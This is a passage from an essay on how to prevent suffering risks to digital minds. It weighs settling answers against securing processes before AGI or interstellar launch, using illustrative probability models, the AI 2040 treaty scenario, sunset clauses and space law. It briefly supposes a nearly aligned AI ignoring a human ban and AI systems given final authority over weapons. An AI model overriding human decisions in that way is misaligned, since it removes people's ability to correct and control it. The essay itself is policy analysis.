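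Torres avoids the weighing by using a different rule. As Philosophical Disquisitions explains, he rejects Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of maximizing the chance of an acceptable outcome. He prefers maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and he thinks it gives a decisive reason not to colonize space. The worst outcome of staying home is smaller by a factor of about 10^21, but it would still be a suffering risk, since the Sun alone could power more than enough artificial minds for that.

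Maximin also assumes that the people who apply it will still be in charge when launch becomes possible. If a cruel ruler or a nearly aligned AI is in charge instead, it could ignore their ban.

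## What has to be settled before each event?

People who want to prevent suffering risks can prepare for AGI or for launch by settling an answer or by securing a process. Settling an answer means deciding which states count as suffering and what nobody may do to beings in those states. Securing a process means securing institutions that can still find the answer later and make people follow it. A law against running software that shows certain signs of distress is an answer. A court that can extend the law to new kinds of mind, and whose rulings the police and their AI systems obey, is part of a process.

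### What each side needs

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney describes four conditions for making a lasting improvement. The new state of affairs must be better than the alternative. People must be able to make it more likely. It must last once it exists, and the alternative must be one that would also have lasted.

Suppose a law against creating suffering minds passes shortly before AGI. If an AGI-run government then freezes existing laws, this one meets all four conditions and may matter for millions of years. If society stays open, a later legislature could repeal the law, or could have passed it anyway, so passing it early makes less difference. Settling the question early therefore matters most if AGI is the point of no return.

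Tarsney also distinguishes two reasons for doubting that anyone can improve the far future. People may lack the power to make a lasting difference, or they may have the power but be unable to tell which actions would help. Waiting tends to make it easier to tell which actions would help, but harder to make a lasting difference. The difficulty of telling what would help is serious, since even expert forecasters sometimes do little better than chance, and few people in history are known to have correctly predicted the effects of their actions centuries ahead. This is a reason to settle on a process for deciding, rather than a fixed answer, wherever people can.

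The table shows what each position requires.

| | Needed before AGI | Needed before launch |
|---|---|---|
| If AGI is the point of no return | A correct answer, or a process that nobody can use AGI to shut down | Nothing new, as long as probes carry the answer or process already in force |
| If launch is the point of no return | A process that survives until launch | A correct answer, or a process that travels with the probes |

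Whether the point of no return is AGI or launch, a process for finding an answer has to be in place before AGI. If it is launch, the answer itself can come later, but only if people are still free to look for it. In his Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests several ways to protect that freedom. Developers could build AI systems that refuse to help with coups, and governments could buy military AI from more than one supplier and have several branches of the state oversee it. He also wants AI advisers with enough moral character to push back when a leader asks for something narrow or selfish.

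The law will treat AI systems in some way when AGI arrives, whether or not anybody has planned for it. MacAskill's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* predicts that governments will soon give AI systems at least some rights, if only because it will be useful for them to sign contracts. He warns that the first legal decisions could set a precedent for how people treat digital beings, who may eventually make up almost the entire population. A legislature that lets AI systems sign contracts but ignores whether they can be harmed has in effect decided not to protect them from harm, and that decision becomes permanent if the law does.

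### A model with invented numbers

The trade-off between an early answer and a better one depends on when the outcome becomes permanent. The following probabilities are invented, only to show how the reasoning works.

| When the outcome becomes permanent | Probability |
|---|---|
| At AGI | 0.4 |
| Between AGI and launch | 0.3 |
| At launch | 0.2 |
| Later, or never | 0.1 |

One group works out a final answer before AGI. The questions are hard and the group has little time, so the answer has only a 30 per cent chance of being right. But it is in force from the start, so it applies in every row of the table, and the chance of a good outcome is 0.30.

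A second group waits, gets help from advanced AI, and finishes just before launch. Its answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right, but it counts only if the outcome is still open, which has a probability of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The chance of a good outcome is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is lower than the early group's, even though the late answer is much more likely to be right. With these odds, a late answer that was certain to be right would raise the chance only to 0.3, the same as the early group's.

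If an early answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right and a later one has an 80 per cent chance, waiting is better when the chance that matters are still open on the eve of launch is greater than 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. Two people could therefore agree about how good each answer would be and still disagree about whether to wait, because one puts the chance that matters are still open at 0.3 and the other at 0.5. If the early answer had only a 20 per cent chance of being right, the threshold would fall to 0.25, and waiting would be better on either estimate.

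A third group writes an early answer but keeps the right to revise it. If the outcome becomes permanent before launch, they have the early answer, and otherwise they have the late one. Their chance of a good outcome is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.45. They could do better still by also revising the answer soon after AGI. The last row of the next table shows the result if this first revision has a 55 per cent chance of being right and comes in time for every case in the second column.

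| Strategy | Permanent at AGI | Permanent between AGI and launch | Still open on the eve of launch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer before AGI | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Answer on the eve of launch only | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Early answer, revised before launch | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Early answer, revised after AGI and again before launch | 0.12 | 0.165 | 0.24 | 0.525 |

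The advantage of revising depends on who does it. Anyone with the right to revise a ban on cruelty can also remove it. In the third row, revising is still better than leaving the early answer alone unless the chance that a hostile group takes over the revision and replaces the answer with a bad one is above 62.5 per cent. The threshold is this high because the late answer is so much better than the early one if no takeover happens.

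The model also assumes that the choice of strategy doesn't change the probabilities. In practice, making an early answer final would require an institution strong enough to prevent all later changes, and building one would move the point of no return to AGI. The other strategies would then be unavailable, and there would be a 70 per cent chance that the institution was enforcing a mistake.

### A treaty between AGI and launch

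The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which people settle these questions between the two events. The project recommends this future rather than predicting it. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments stop a race that would have produced superintelligence in 2030, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains the main steps:

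1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of AI chips, track down about 98.5 per cent of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect.
2. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Millions or billions of copies work on making AI trustworthy, while people debate what values it should have.
3. Around 2040, once they are very confident in the AI, they give it the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. Human governments still make policy.
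4. The AI then develops superintelligence, which solves whatever philosophical problems can be solved and helps governments plan the settlement of space.

In a supplement and an epilogue, which cover the last step, delegates negotiate a treaty on space with the help of superintelligent advisers before anybody colonizes other stars. The treaty divides up cosmic resources and gives everyone certain rights, including protection from torture and slavery. According to the supplement, advanced AI might have to think hard to work out exactly what this covers. Unsolved questions include what makes an experience negative and whether a bad experience might be acceptable if someone needed it to have a very good life.

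The treaty meets the launch claim's requirement, because people settle the answer after AGI but before any colony is out of reach. But the process for settling it has to be secured before AGI. By the time the delegates meet, AI systems already have the final say over the most dangerous weapons. Astral Codex Ten guesses that each country will either give its AI systems its own values or let companies and individuals choose, and that the systems will then bargain over any conflicts. If most of those systems have been taught that software can't suffer, they may bring that view to the treaty.

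A reader raised the more basic objection that advisers good enough at philosophy to define torture could probably solve most other moral problems with a little more time. In that case, the reader argued, the delegates should ask them what an ideal civilization would look like and negotiate from there. The reader also pointed out that the scenario never explained how the advisers became good at philosophy and seemed to assume that superintelligence would automatically make them so.

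One of the scenario's authors largely agreed. He thought the AI systems might solve nearly all the problems, and that letting them do so was basically the right plan. The team had described a specific treaty only to show what a solution might look like. He also conceded that making AI good enough at philosophy to do this could be very difficult and might not happen by default, and he wished the team had thought about it more carefully. In the scenario, many people have years of access to AI of roughly human ability, and he hoped they would use it to make progress on the problem.

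Extra time would help only if people could recognize progress. Programmers can test code by running it, but nobody has a reliable test for suffering to check theories of it against, and a very persuasive adviser may be hard to tell from a wise one. People could try indirect tests, such as training a system only on texts written before the campaign against slavery began and seeing whether it concluded that slavery was wrong. If no test worked, the late answer in the model might be much less than 80 per cent likely to be right. At 40 per cent, waiting until the eve of launch would give a total of 0.12, while revising an early answer would give 0.33, still slightly better than never revising it.

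One critic of the treaty argued that its bans on slavery and torture are poorly defined and nowhere near enough to protect people in regions settled by fanatics. A defender replied that the obvious alternative is an all-out struggle between ideologies, and that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other arrangements. Another critic expected religious believers to use AI assistants to make their faith permanent, much as MacAskill fears. Beliefs about artificial minds could become permanent in the same way. If enough voters had made themselves certain that machines feel nothing, nobody would use a right to revise the treaty.

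The treaty's division of the stars could also become permanent. The LessWrong post *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that people could sell their claims in space, so whoever was rich when AGI arrived might end up owning most of the universe. It proposes forbidding these sales or allocating the stars in stages, for example everything within 1,000 light-years now and each further 1,000 light-years through some later competition or civic process. The scenario itself raises a similar option, allocating 10 per cent of resources at once, 10 per cent after a century, 10 per cent after a millennium and so on.

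This matters for suffering because people can attach new conditions to whatever they haven't yet given away. If somebody proved 500 years after the treaty that a common kind of artificial mind suffers, owners would already hold 20 per cent of resources, but nobody could use the remaining 80 per cent without accepting a rule to protect those minds. But people would still need ways to stop owners from taking the rest and to prevent anyone from copying themselves to win a larger share in later rounds.

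### Laws that expire

MacAskill proposes a simpler way to keep decisions open. In his essay for Forethought, he suggests that any major new law or institution should end after a set time, such as 20 years, unless people renew it. Thomas Jefferson made the same argument to James Madison, saying that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every law should lapse after 19 years.

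MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years, which came into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States because the first terms were temporary. MacAskill thinks temporary rules are particularly suitable for questions nobody yet knows how to answer, such as the rights of AI systems and the use of space resources.

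AI makes it harder to choose a time limit. If digital minds think a hundred times as fast as people, 20 calendar years will seem like 2,000 years to them. A law about such minds could last for many of their generations before anyone has to reconsider it. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law might instead expire after the world's computers have done a certain amount of computation.

An expiry date can also remove a good law. Suppose a ban on creating suffering minds needs renewal every 20 years, and each vote has a 95 per cent chance of passing. The ban has a 60 per cent chance of lasting 200 years without a break, and an 8 per cent chance of lasting a thousand. People who want to prevent suffering might therefore prefer to let permissions expire but keep prohibitions in force until somebody changes them. For example, a company could get a 20-year licence to run a new kind of mind, and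 would have to stop when it ended unless it could show that the minds were well.

Expiry dates can't restrain a government that controls their renewal. A dictator with loyal AI soldiers could hold each renewal vote on schedule and win it. So these clauses work best before anyone has that much power, and they depend on the protections against coups that MacAskill recommends alongside them.

### Rules about leaving the Solar System

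Existing law hardly regulates interstellar launch. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 sets no outer boundary on the space it covers, so its ban on claiming territory formally applies around other stars too. Each country has to authorize and supervise what its companies do in space, and must act with "due regard" to the interests of others. But a country doesn't need anybody else's permission to launch a probe to another star, and the treaty doesn't protect beings that a colony might create. The treaty has no enforcement agency, so compliance depends largely on goodwill, and a country can leave with a year's notice.

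According to Forethought, it is unclear which private uses of space resources would break the treaty. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill suggests pushing for an international understanding that nobody can gain ownership simply by seizing resources first. He also wants people to work out a good way of dividing the resources in advance, in case that understanding fails once they become valuable.

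MacAskill also proposes adding a short clause to new space laws and treaties. It would make travel beyond the Solar System, or any ownership claim there, conditional on international agreement. Another version would allow such travel only if inspectors could verify that its purpose was scientific. He thinks such a clause might pass without much resistance. He suggests that governments don't seriously discuss large-scale settlement, presumably because they consider it vanishingly unlikely within 10 to 30 years. Their disbelief could make the clause easy to pass, but it could also mean that nobody prepares to enforce it.

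Restrictions could instead start automatically. MacAskill suggests that they might take effect once AI progress began to accelerate sharply, or once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Countries would then have to accept the rules while they still thought the question was hypothetical and didn't know who would be ahead when the rules took effect.

Stone goes further and calls for a ban on interstellar travel until people have solved galactic governance. He points out that humanity is in an unusually strong position now because it could still ensure that no future star system ever becomes more powerful than the system that governs it. Settling other stars too early would lose this advantage. He rejects leaving the problem to superintelligent AI, because a mission might depart before a trustworthy superintelligence exists.

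Forethought similarly accepts that its plan to put an enforcer on every probe might require delaying the first probes. People would need time to reflect on the enforcers' rules, and they might have to wait until they had discovered nearly every important technology and knew what the enforcers had to guard against.

A ban aimed at suffering could be narrower than Stone's. It could cover only the kinds of mission on Peppiatt's list and allow gram-sized flyby probes.

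These rules may be needed early, because people can divide distant territory very quickly once they think they can reach it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *carving up the future* gives the example of Spain and Portugal, which agreed a treaty dividing the non-Christian world between them within 15 months of Columbus's return from the Americas in March 1493. They had no maps, only accounts of one voyage to the Caribbean, and Columbus insisted that he had reached Asia. The treaty exempted lands that already had a Christian ruler, but the people who lived in the Americas had no say. If governments divide the stars just as fast, the minds that will live there may be in the same position, unless a rule to protect them already exists.

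### What waiting costs

Ord estimates that one part in five billion of the reachable volume becomes unreachable each year. At that rate, a ten-thousand-year pause for reflection would put only two millionths of it out of reach. In the model above, raising the chance of a right answer from 30 to 31 per cent would make the future about 3 per cent better in expectation, which would justify a delay of more than 150 million years on these grounds alone. People who care only about preventing suffering needn't count the lost galaxies against a delay.

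Humanity might also die out while it waited. Stone thinks this is a poor reason to hurry, since almost none of the disasters that could strike a single planet would leave Earth less habitable than Mars. He would make life on Earth safer before sending a fragile society to places where survival is harder.

The larger danger is that the ban fails. MacAskill discusses a similar problem with agreements to slow down AI. Each country might prefer that everyone go slowly, but each would gain by secretly speeding up. If countries can quickly detect cheating, they can respond in kind, which gives each a reason to keep the agreement. He expects this to work better for factories and power stations, which are visible and take time to build, than for software.

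A country that learns of a launch afterwards can't bring the probe back. But the launcher for a fast probe would need a great deal of energy and industry in space, which others could see. An agreement would therefore have to limit the construction of launchers and give inspectors access to them, not just punish launches.

Judging by arms control, such agreements tend to be temporary. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before the two countries let the last one expire in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. The scenario's planners therefore want to finish within a decade or two. They also worry that a country could use hidden chips to build dangerous AI within a little over a decade, and that better chips and software will eventually let anybody train one on a few scattered computers.

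How long people should wait depends on how reliably the ban holds. In this example, again with invented numbers, an answer given today has a 30 per cent chance of being right. That chance rises towards 80 per cent, and the gap halves every 20 years. If the ban fails before people settle on an answer, the outcome is assumed to be bad. The table shows the chance that the ban holds until people settle on an answer and that the answer is right.

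| Years waited | Chance that the answer is right | Ban has a 3% risk of failing each year | Ban has a 1% risk | Ban has a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 45% | 33% | 40% | 44% |
| 30 | 62% | 25% | 46% | 60% |
| 90 | 78% | 5% | 31% | 71% |
| 200 | 80% | 0.2% | 11% | 65% |

An agreement that lasts 33 years on average, roughly as long as the START treaties, has about a 3 per cent risk of failing each year. With a ban that fragile, the best wait is less than ten years and improves the odds only slightly. The best wait is about 30 years if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and about 90 years if it is 0.1 per cent. Even the most reliable ban in the table has a yearly failure rate five million times the rate at which galaxies become unreachable.

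Having a provisional answer already in force would improve the figures for every wait, because a failed ban would not always lead to a bad outcome. The improvement would be largest for the weakest bans. If rules protecting artificial minds were already built into AI systems and industrial designs, a group that broke the ban might take those rules along without choosing to.
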